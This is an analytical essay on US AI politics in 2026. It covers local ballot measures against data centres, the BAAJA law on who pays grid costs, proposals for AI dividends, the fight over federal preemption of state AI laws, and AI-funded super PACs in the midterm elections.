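A data centre can raise or lower its neighbours' electricity bills, depending on how much the utility has to build and who pays for it. Regulators can change who pays. One Oregon power company raised data centres' bills by 30% and cut residential bills by 1.3%, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senate kills bill that could potentially shield Americans* (2026). Costs can also cross state lines. Maryland has complained to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees power lines between states, about billions of dollars in grid costs from data centres, according to Inside Climate News' *FERC Order Bolsters Maryland Case Against Billions in Data Center Grid Costs*. Maryland households can't vote on a project in another state, so a complaint to a federal regulator is one of their few options.

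### What voters did about data centres

People who live near a planned data centre know that they would face the noise, water use and loss of farmland, while most of the people who use the AI live elsewhere. This reverses the usual problem that Olson described, because here the objectors are few, live close together and each have a lot at stake.

In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed the first referendum against data centres by roughly two to one (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*). In Monterey Park, California, 88% voted for a permanent ban (Fox Business, *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*). On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them (National Law Review, 2026, *Data Centers on the Ballot*). The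 exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, which rejected an extra review for industrial projects. Other tallies differ a little. *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (FOX 2 Detroit, 2026) gives 44 approved restrictions, and *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites a count of 46 out of 47 for the whole year.

Many of the measures fall short of a full ban. The most common kind, especially in the Midwest, limits a data centre's power demand, typically to 25 megawatts. Others pause new projects, for example for 180 days, or require voters to approve them. One measure in Kansas places a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18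 communities* reports that voters in Piqua, Ohio, banned data centres and removed three city commissioners who had approved one for Meta.

Across the local ballot measures to limit data centres, 77% of voters backed limits, and citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). A campaign group, Data Center Resistance, estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. The towns that voted were not typical, because people tend to organise petitions where they already object to a project. About 80% of voters in several Ohio towns backed limits, but in an October poll of the whole state, 55% opposed data centres in their communities.

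Local limits on data centres have had little effect on construction so far. State law often protects approved projects, and most of those in Ohio will go ahead, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts into service by 2027. The limits may even help owners of existing centres, who will face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents, according to National Law Review. Stigler thought firms would lobby for such barriers to entry, but these limits came from opponents of data centres.

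Some companies have responded by promising to accept fewer tax breaks, keep fewer secrets or pay host communities more, according to the Associated Press's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. President Trump advised towns, "Make them pay you, make them pay your community, but don't shut them off." This is the bargain in the example of the 100 voters, with each town negotiating separately.

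### Federal action on energy costs

Washington's response went from a voluntary pledge to a binding law within nine months. In March 2026 Trump announced a Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI promised that consumers would not pay for the data centre build-out. In July he extended it to governors and utilities. The pledge is not binding, and Trump had called it "PR help".

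Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have told state regulators to consider making large electricity users pay for the infrastructure they need. Opponents, mostly Democrats, called it toothless because regulators could consider the idea and reject it. On September 30 the bill won 57 votes in the Senate, three short of the 60 it needed.

Members of Congress proposed stronger versions. In the House, Greg Landsman's No Harm Data Centers Act would make data centres pay the full cost of their energy and infrastructure, according to Crowell & Moring. The Power for the People Act would promote separate rates and connection queues for data centres. In the Senate, Adam Schiff's Energy Cost Fairness and Reliability Act of 2026 would require FERC to write rules for connecting very large users to the grid.

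The measure that passed was the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, or BAAJA, which Trump signed on December 3, 2026. The Senate had passed it by 62 to 33, and the House by 249 to 176, with 46 Democrats in favour and 165 against, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026). National Law Review's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026) explains the main cost rules. Utilities may not charge other retail customers for the extra costs of serving a data centre. The data centre must put up money or a financial guarantee before the utility builds anything, and the utility can still recover its costs if the data centre leaves early. FERC must also revise what data centres pay for long-distance power lines.

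The guarantee addresses the commitment problem because the utility holds the company's money or guarantee from the start, so households don't have to trust the company to pay later. But the retail protections cover only sites that connect on or after December 3, so they don't reduce the costs households already bear for older centres.

Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat who co-wrote BAAJA, cites an estimate by the consulting firm Grid Strategies that data centres will pay about $55 billion towards transmission costs over ten years, $35 billion more than under the old rules (Utah Public Radio, *Trump signs “BAAJA” bill featuring sweeping federal reforms*, 2026). If all of the extra $35 billion went towards lowering household bills, each of America's roughly 130 million households would save about $27 a year.

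In return, developers get faster approvals. BAAJA shortens the time for challenging a project on environmental grounds, limits who can sue and makes it harder for courts to block construction (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). Aaron Weiss of the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group, told the Mountain West News Bureau that the law cuts communities out of decisions. Households won protection on their bills, which helps people who minded only about that, but people who oppose a project altogether lost some of their means of stopping it.

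### Does opposition to a building become support for rules on models?

BAAJA's rules would apply to data centres whether or not they were used for AI. Much of the local opposition to data centres also has little to do with what they are used for. WVXU's reporter in Ohio found that voters worried mainly about electricity bills, and also about noise, pollution, water and secretive officials. Angela Huffman, who campaigned against the data centre project in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, told WOWO that she doesn't oppose AI in general.

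Some politicians connect opposition to data centres with limits on AI development. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, built his campaign on opposition to local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development. Voters may be connecting the two as well. In an NBC exit poll cited by NDTV Profit (2026), two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. Another exit poll, cited by Crowell & Moring, found that 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their choice. That question combined the two subjects, so the result doesn't show how many of those voters cared about the models.

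Limits on buildings are also a poor substitute for limits on models. As a rough calculation, an AI chip of the kind used for training in 2024 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and supporting equipment, so a 25-megawatt site could run about 18,000 of them. If each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the site would reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in state AI laws, in a little over five months. Newer chips would take less time. A town that limits each data centre to 25 megawatts could therefore still host the training of a model that the state laws cover. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI and Anthropic are already seeking sites of 20 to 30 megawatts.

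The organisations built by campaigners against data centres may matter more for rules on AI models than the limits on data centres do. Conserve Ohio, a statewide group that helped towns write their measures, is collecting signatures for a state constitutional amendment against large data centres. Its volunteers now know how to draft a measure, gather signatures and win a vote, and safety campaigners would need the same skills for a ballot measure on frontier developers. It is unclear whether the volunteers would work on such a measure, since many might stop campaigning once the data centre was cancelled or their bills fell.

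### Proposals to share the gains

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a National Workforce Transition Fund in July 2026. Crowell & Moring says that it would draw on revenue "generated by the depreciation of AI data center infrastructure" and pay for retraining, tuition and grants to employers who keep their staff, but gives no total. Depreciation is the yearly loss in value of equipment, which companies deduct from their taxable profits. If Warner means to slow those deductions down, the extra revenue would come early and then shrink. At the 21% corporate rate, a company that deducts $10 billion of servers at once saves $2.1 billion in tax that year. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save $420 million a year. The government would collect $1.68 billion more in the first year and give it all back over the next four, so the fund would need ever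 more data centres to keep its income up.

Other proposals would tax AI companies or give the public a stake in them. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested to Axios that perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from the use of their models could go to the government for redistribution. In a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an American Equity Fund. Each year, large companies would give the fund shares worth 2.5% of their value, landowners would pay it 2.5% of the value of their land, and every adult would receive a payment. According to NCRC's *Mobility Monitor*, Sanders and Khanna have pursued taxes on the rich, which would also apply to AI fortunes.

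The table shows roughly what different approaches might pay each of about 270 million American adults. The middle row is an illustration, and the figure for Altman's fund comes from Altman.

| Approach | Assumptions | Yearly payment per adult |
|---|---|---|
| 3% tax on AI revenue | $100 billion of revenue | $11 |
| Public fund owning 5% of AI companies | Companies worth $5 trillion, and the fund pays out 4% a year | $37 |
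| American Equity Fund | All large companies and private land, after both double in value over ten years | $13,500 |

At these sizes, a tax on AI companies alone would give each person very little. Altman's figure is much larger because the fund would draw on the whole economy. If the government paid only the people who lose, as the winners do in the example, the same $3 billion from a 3% tax would give 100,000 displaced workers $30,000 each. But officials would have to identify those workers, and the payroll evidence suggests that many are people whom firms never hired.

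Payments to everyone may be easier to defend politically, but they can also be cut. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on its oil revenue. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. In 2016, when the state was short of money, the governor cut that year's payment roughly in half, and the state supreme court upheld the cut, which gives people some reason to doubt that an AI dividend would last.

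### Would sharing weaken the demand for safety rules?

People with a financial stake in AI might resist anything that slowed it down. Suppose a year's pause would halve a person's AI dividend that year, but the person thinks it would also cut their risk of death by one in 10,000. If they value their life at $10 million, the pause is worth $1,000 to them. With a dividend of $37, the pause costs them about $18 and they should support it. With Altman's $13,500, it costs them $6,750 and they should oppose it, unless they think the danger is much greater. Small dividends are therefore unlikely to stop people who fear catastrophe from supporting a pause, but very large ones might.

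Governments could change their views in the same way. New Jersey and Delaware kept their company laws loose because they had come to rely on the fees companies paid. A government that received much of its revenue from AI would be similarly tempted to keep its AI rules loose, and a public fund that owned shares in developers would lose money whenever regulators delayed a model.

On the other hand, a stake could give the public more control. A fund that held voting shares could press a company to change, for example by voting for directors who favour outside audits, without needing 60 votes in the Senate. A stake would also make millions of people follow the industry's performance, as freight customers followed railroad rates, though they might look only at the size of the payment.

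Sharing AI's gains could weaken the coalition for safety rules even if it changed nobody's mind about safety. Some people support limits on AI because they fear for their jobs or their bills, and they may leave the coalition once they receive compensation. BAAJA gives households part of what they wanted on electricity but places no requirements on the companies that train models. The loss might be limited, since support for regulation in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey didn't depend on people's occupation. But the order in which laws pass could matter, because unions that win a transition fund first will have less reason to help with a safety law later. Safety campaigners would do better to seek the fund and the safety rules in one bill, provided the payments win more votes than the taxes behind them lose.

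## What has the fight over overriding state AI laws shown?

Since 2025 the White House and Republican leaders in Congress have tried to override state AI laws, mostly with the industry's support. The fight is a useful test of public pressure because the companies and most voters wanted different things. In an Annenberg survey from early 2026, 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI (cited in Hendrix 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

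Polls repeatedly found majorities like this, but some states passed laws while others weakened or dropped them, and Congress passed none of the proposals to override state laws. Something other than general public opinion must explain these differences.

### Governors as the obstacle

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024 by about three votes to one in each house. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, arguing that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

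Newsom could not easily tell what voters thought of SB 1047. Polls paid for by the bill's supporters found Californians in favour by wide margins. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, in which people were told that startups might face fines of tens of millions of dollars, found more against it than for it. Most voters had probably never heard of the bill, so he risked little by vetoing it. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it had not overridden one in more than 40 years.

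Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, who had dropped the audits and liability. Public worry about AI gave Wiener a reason to try again, but the governor's objections largely determined the second bill's contents.

New York followed a similar course. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul signed it on condition that the legislature amend it afterwards, as New York governors often do. The changes removed the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought the rest close to California's law. The deal also created the new regulatory office in the Department of Financial Services.

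Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont opposed AI bills that the state senate passed in 2024 and 2025, and both died in the House. In 2026 he signed SB 5, a broad AI law, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Growing public worry may have changed his mind, or he may have found this bill easier on business than the earlier ones.

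Legislatures in these states were more willing to act than governors. A legislator can build a reputation by writing a bill, while a governor answers for jobs and tax revenue across the state. Companies that oppose a bill can also persuade one governor more easily than a majority of legislators.

### How Colorado replaced its law

Colorado passed the first broad state AI law, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It required companies to take care to avoid discrimination when they used AI to help decide who got a job, a loan, a home or medical care, and it put the same duty on the developers that supplied the systems. As a result, many employers and public bodies opposed the law, as well as technology firms.

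Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law with reservations. Almost at once he, the bill's sponsor Robert Rodriguez and the attorney general Phil Weiser wrote a letter promising to revise it, citing the technology industry's concerns (The Colorado Sun, 2026). Talks failed in the 2025 session. In a special session that August, sponsors told colleagues that they had a deal, but business and technology leaders then opposed it, mainly because of a clause on liability, according to The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*. Legislators agreed only to postpone the law from February to June 2026.

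Polis then formed a working group with members from business, technology, labour and civil rights groups. It met in private from October 2025 and announced a unanimous plan on March 17, 2026, according to Clark Hill's *Colorado Working Group Agree on Fix for Controversial Colorado AI Act* (2026). The legislature passed the resulting bill, SB 26-189, by 34 to 1 and 57 to 6, according to Compliance Hub (2026). Polis signed it on May 14, and the 2024 law never took effect.

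The replacement drops the duty to avoid discrimination, the risk-management programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that had supported the original. From January 2027, companies must tell people when AI will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against the person, the company must explain it within 30 days, let the person correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human review the decision. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, usually after giving a company 60 days to fix the problem, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

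Federal pressure can't explain much of this. The working group had already agreed on its plan when Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado over the 2024 law in April, in a case the Justice Department joined. The court paused enforcement without ruling on xAI's arguments, because the state was likely to replace the law anyway, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws came before the agreement and may have hastened it. But Polis had wanted changes since 2024, and in 2025 he supported a federal ban on state AI laws, which his attorney general opposed.

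Voters played little part. *New Poll* (2026), from the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate concentration, found that 78% of likely Colorado voters would ban companies from using personal data to set individual prices or wages. Nearly three-quarters of those polled had heard little or nothing of the practice. If they knew as little about SB 24-205, few would have noticed its repeal. No job applicant in Colorado had ever used the law, so it also had no beneficiaries to defend it the way freight customers had defended railroad regulation. Unions and consumer advocates did defend it, which is probably why the state still requires notice and human review.

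Javier Mabrey, a Denver Democrat, voted for the weaker law because "some regulation is better than none". He told the House that politicians across the country avoid the subject for fear that technology donors will campaign against them, according to AM 1460 The Answer's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation*. His claim is hard to check, because such fear would mostly keep bills from being written. Alex Bores, who sponsored RAISE in the New York Assembly, lost a race for Congress in 2026, which is unlikely to have eased that fear.

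### Seven attempts to override the states

The table lists the main federal attempts in order. Those that went through Congress mostly got narrower.

| Attempt | What it would do to state laws | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, mid-2025 | Stop enforcement of most state AI laws for ten years | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Defence bill, late 2025 | Add preemption to a bill Congress passes every year | Congress left it out |
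| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Sue states and withhold some federal money | In force |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Ask Congress to override laws that impose "undue burdens" | Not enacted |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Override laws on how developers build models, for three years | Sponsors split it into separate bills |
| FTC policy statement, July 2026 | Treat some state laws as invalid under existing federal law | Still a proposal |
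| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Bar state duties on developers in three areas | In committee, with a sponsor rewriting it |

Of the attempts to override state AI laws, the moratorium came closest to succeeding. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a large tax and spending bill that included it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she hadn't known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted against the bill if she had. Budget bills of this kind are exempt from the Senate's 60-vote rule but may contain only provisions that affect the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tied the moratorium to federal funds. Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so the moratorium would survive unless four of them sided with the Democrats.

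Forty attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the ban. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first agreed with Cruz on a five-year version that exempted laws protecting children and artists. Child-safety groups and conservative activists objected that the exemptions were too weak, and she withdrew her support a day later. On July 1 she moved to strike the ban, and 99 senators voted in favor.

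That vote makes the opposition look more solid than it was. Cruz voted to remove his own provision because by then it was going to lose. The campaign had needed to win over only a handful of Republicans, and it did so through officials and organised groups in their own states and party. Cruz was soon calling the idea "not at all dead", according to Butler (2025) in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI*. The next attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed that December. While it was under way, the advocacy group Demand Progress ran an online poll, published in *National AI Toplines* (2025). It found that 70% of likely voters, including 58% of Republicans, distrusted AI companies to put enough weight on safety.

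### Pressure without Congress

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme.

Democratic governors in New York and Connecticut signed AI laws anyway. The administration had more influence in Utah, a Republican state. Doug Fiefia, a Republican and former Google sales manager, had proposed HB 286, which would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent, but in February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state senate that it was "unfixable", and it died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June Fiefia challenged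 a sitting state senator in the Republican primary and won with 69.5% of the vote. Primary voters may have had other reasons to prefer him, but opposing the White House on AI didn't prevent him from winning.

The framework that the White House sent to Congress in March took account of why the moratorium had failed. It would let states enforce general laws that protect children and consumers, and it proposed federal protections for children (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). It also opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reported that House leaders hoped to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills. Blackburn, who had brought down the moratorium, wrote her own bill combining preemption with protections for children and artists. She seems to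 have objected more to what was offered in exchange for overriding state laws than to overriding them.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, tried another way to override state AI laws. Its proposed statement of July 1 treats it as deception if a company, because of a state law, adjusts its chatbot's answers to avoid disadvantaging some group and doesn't tell users. A state law that required this would conflict with federal law and be "impliedly preempted" (FTC, 2026). The FTC gave Colorado's AI Act as an example. A chatbot's ordinary errors would not in themselves count as deception.

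In the statement, the FTC concedes that its founding act does not expressly override state law, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). The digital rights group EFF (2026) and two allies replied that the commission was exceeding its authority, and that letting it judge which AI answers are accurate would violate the First Amendment. Miller and Whitford's *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* (2026) reported that even some supporters of preemption doubted the proposal would work. The commission can adopt such a statement without a vote by the public or Congress, so popular pressure has little influence on it. A court would still have to agree that the state law is invalid.

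### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that Trahan agreed because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. The draft combined new federal duties for frontier developers with a three-year override of state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

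*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would also override a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarking, but not state rules on how people use AI. Bullock, a lawyer who works on AI safety, expected courts to find that it overrides more than that. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down part of a California law that banned the sale of certain pig meat, because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. Similarly, if a state rule on how chatbots talk to children forced companies to retrain their models, a court might treat it as a rule on development.

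Unions, consumer groups and a House Democratic commission on AI rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI safety rules, was already running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the three-year freeze. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter".

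Seven weeks after the draft, its sponsors introduced the safety part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would override the states in only three areas, which Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

- what developers must publish about catastrophic risk, such as safety frameworks
- audits and other checks by outside organisations
- reports of safety incidents

States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in these areas. Despite the word "new", the clause is aimed at existing laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the summary. States would keep laws that protect minors, laws that apply to everyone, and rules for the companies and people who use AI. California's whistleblower protection would presumably stand, because it falls outside the three areas. The summary gives no expiry date for the override, whereas the June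 draft's would have ended after three years.

In exchange, the federal duties would be stronger than the states' in several ways. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents. Those with at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years and more than $50 million in revenue would also need a yearly audit. The largest, with $10 billion of spending and $5 billion in revenue, would have to keep a government-licensed assessor with access to their unredacted records. The Commerce Department could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. The maximum penalty per violation per day would be $10 million for defying such an order and $1 million for breaching the other duties. A large developer that went 30 days without publishing its framework could owe $30 million,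 compared with at most $1 million in California if the state's attorney general treated the lapse as one violation.

The narrower bill was much closer to what critics had asked for. Bullock thought most of the AI safety community, and many child-safety advocates, would drop their opposition if Congress replaced only the state frontier laws with equivalent federal ones. Scott Peters, one of the sponsors, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups for the changes, as quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Jay Obernolte's office. Polls hadn't changed between June and July, so organised opposition explains the changes to the bill better than public opinion at large does.

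The bill then waited in committee. In September, Obernolte still hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). On November 19, sixteen days after Democrats won the House and the Senate, Trahan published a new summary that would change the override to floor preemption, which lets stricter state laws survive. Her rewrite would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models, according to Lau and colleagues. Obernolte had not agreed to these changes.

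Voters influenced Trahan's rewrite more than any of the other steps, though indirectly, through an election that changed which side had to make concessions. Obernolte had insisted on preemption in exchange for his support, which Trahan will need much less in January. Few people can have voted with floor preemption in mind, and many Democrats would have won without AI as an issue.

### What a patchwork costs

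Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, argues that companies operating across the country need one set of rules. States can define the same AI product differently, and their requirements can conflict. Some online safety laws, for instance, require companies to check users' ages, while others restrict the data they would use to do it. Keith reports that Schruers told a December 1 panel that small businesses suffer most and may withdraw from some states.

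In November 2025 CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which he expects because companies would adopt AI faster. Federal taxes take roughly 17% of national output, so the estimate implies about $3.3 trillion of extra output, or a little under 1% of the total over the period. That is a large effect to attribute to state AI laws, many of which cover narrow subjects such as deepfakes. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

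It also measures the wrong thing for the current bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would leave in place most of the 131 state AI laws that Wagener counted as enacted in 2025. Businesses would still pay whatever those remaining laws cost them.

State officials reply that Congress has had years to act and hasn't. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said on the same panel. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, argues that Congress should match the strongest protections states have adopted, which would leave few states with a reason to go further. But Fiefia also said that Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which is what the FRONTIER Act covers. The states' case is strongest against broad preemption. If narrow preemption replaced their frontier laws with stricter federal duties, they would lose little except the chance to add rules later. Bullock cares most about that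 chance, because he expects states to pass laws by 2029 that no legislature would have considered in 2026.

### Other explanations

State officials might have fought preemption whatever the public thought, since governors, attorneys general and legislators dislike losing power to Washington. Congress has failed for years to pass a general privacy law, partly because members from California refused to let it override their state's, although few voters choose a candidate based on privacy. That suggests state officials can hold off preemption without much public attention. Polis, however, supported a moratorium that would have limited his own state's powers, perhaps because it would also have freed him from a law he disliked.

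Child-safety groups probably mattered more in this fight than fear of superintelligence. Blackburn broke with Cruz over protections for children and artists, and the March framework and the FRONTIER Act both leave room for state laws that protect minors. Senators also find it harder to refuse parents who have lost a child than to ignore a poll. But the exemptions for children did not end the opposition. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, opposed the June draft because it limited what states could do for workers, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

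The moratorium needed only a simple majority in the Senate and still lost, so Senate procedure does not fully explain its defeat. The 60-vote rule better explains why supporters kept looking for other bills to attach preemption to, both before and after that vote, since a separate bill would have needed at least seven Democrats. Hiding the moratorium in a larger bill worked in the House, where at least one member missed it, but failed in the Senate after campaigners drew attention to it. This fits Schattschneider's view that conflicts turn when the losing side brings in more people.

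Legislative procedure also favoured different sides in Washington and in the states. In Congress, defenders of state laws won whenever nothing passed, and the polls gave wavering members a reason to do nothing. SB 1047's supporters needed a governor to act, and majority support in friendly polls didn't persuade him. Colorado's law had already passed, but its opponents had two years and several legislative sessions to change it, and its defenders had to hold out each time. Weak public support was enough to help stop a sweeping federal ban, but not to get a demanding state law past a reluctant governor or keep one in place.

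A clearer test may come in Utah. Fiefia will enter the state senate in 2027 and plans to reintroduce his bill there, in the chamber where it died. If it passes despite another White House objection, his 39-point primary win will probably be part of the reason.

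## What did AI money and AI voters change in the 2026 US elections?

Doug Fiefia won his Utah primary while attacking AI investors' political spending, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Much of this money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Two networks of super PACs, one seeking light rules for AI developers and the other seeking stricter ones, spent heavily before the November 2026 midterms. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and some then claimed that voters had told them to take on the AI companies.

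### The two networks

Leading the Future, the AI industry's super PAC network, launched in August 2025 and wants a single national set of AI rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million.

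*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes an AI-funded political network with four parts. A central super PAC funds two others, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. A nonprofit, Build American AI, runs issue advertisements. These argue for a policy, or praise or criticise a politician, without asking anyone to vote a particular way, so the nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors.

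Leading the Future is modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and one of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, is a former Fairshake spokesman. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) describes the method as building a huge fund, using it to punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and helping allies in both parties. If the method works, it does so mostly by making other politicians afraid of becoming targets. An $8 million campaign against one candidate costs about $15,000 for each of the 535 members of Congress who might take it as a warning.

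Fairshake's advertisements mostly avoided cryptocurrency, and Leading the Future planned to avoid AI by talking about jobs or immigration instead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Before the Texas primary in March, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican running for the House (The Texas Tribune, 2026). The advertisement called Gober a "Trump conservative" and mentioned technology only as something to invest in to "defeat China". He won the nomination. In Schattschneider's terms, the network was trying to win while keeping the conflict over AI private.

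Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, pointed out a weakness in the comparison between AI and cryptocurrency. Few Americans own cryptocurrency, so few had strong feelings about how the government regulated it, while many more were becoming angry about AI.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up the rival network, Public First, a few months later. It also has an arm for each party and a nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and had given about $40 million in total by the election, according to ynet (2026), which summarises a Politico investigation. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending this money on elections, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to Public First.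 The nonprofit doesn't disclose its donors, but Carson has said they include employees of OpenAI and Google, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu.

The same article says the networks differ less on policy than their fight suggests. Both accept some rules for AI and want to protect children online. Their main dispute is over preemption, which Public First opposes unless the federal safeguards are adequate.

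### Why the spending totals differ

Published totals for the two networks range from about $50 million to almost $120 million, mostly because they count different things. The figure for Leading the Future's primaries comes from TechCrunch, as reported in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

| Count | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| NDTV Profit | Leading the Future, whole election | At least $54 million |
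| NDTV Profit | Public First, whole election, by its own figures | Over $63 million |
| Sledge | Both networks, primaries only, from federal records | $50.7 million |
| UA.News | Leading the Future, primaries only | $27.4 million |
| Stan | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races | $79 million |
| ynet | All groups favouring regulation | $44.4 million |
| ynet | All groups favouring the industry | $27.9 million |

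Super PACs must report to the Federal Election Commission what they spend for or against candidates for Congress. Counts based on those reports leave out state elections, much issue advertising and the networks' running costs. Leading the Future spent about $10 million after the primaries, bringing its spending on Congress to roughly $37 million. The other $17 million of its $54 million must have gone elsewhere, including over $2 million for advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida.

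Public First's network had raised $80 million by the autumn, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. If none of Anthropic's half could go to elections, about $40 million was left for them. That is close to ynet's figure for all the groups favouring regulation but far below Public First's $63 million total, so part of that total probably paid for issue advertising, unless the network raised much more in the last weeks.

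Leading the Future also seems to have had less money than it announced. At the start of the election cycle it announced $140 million in commitments. By June it had raised a little over $75 million, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), and it finished with just over $20 million. The $54 million it spent and the $20 million it had left add up to almost exactly what it had raised by June, so tens of millions of dollars in commitments apparently never arrived.

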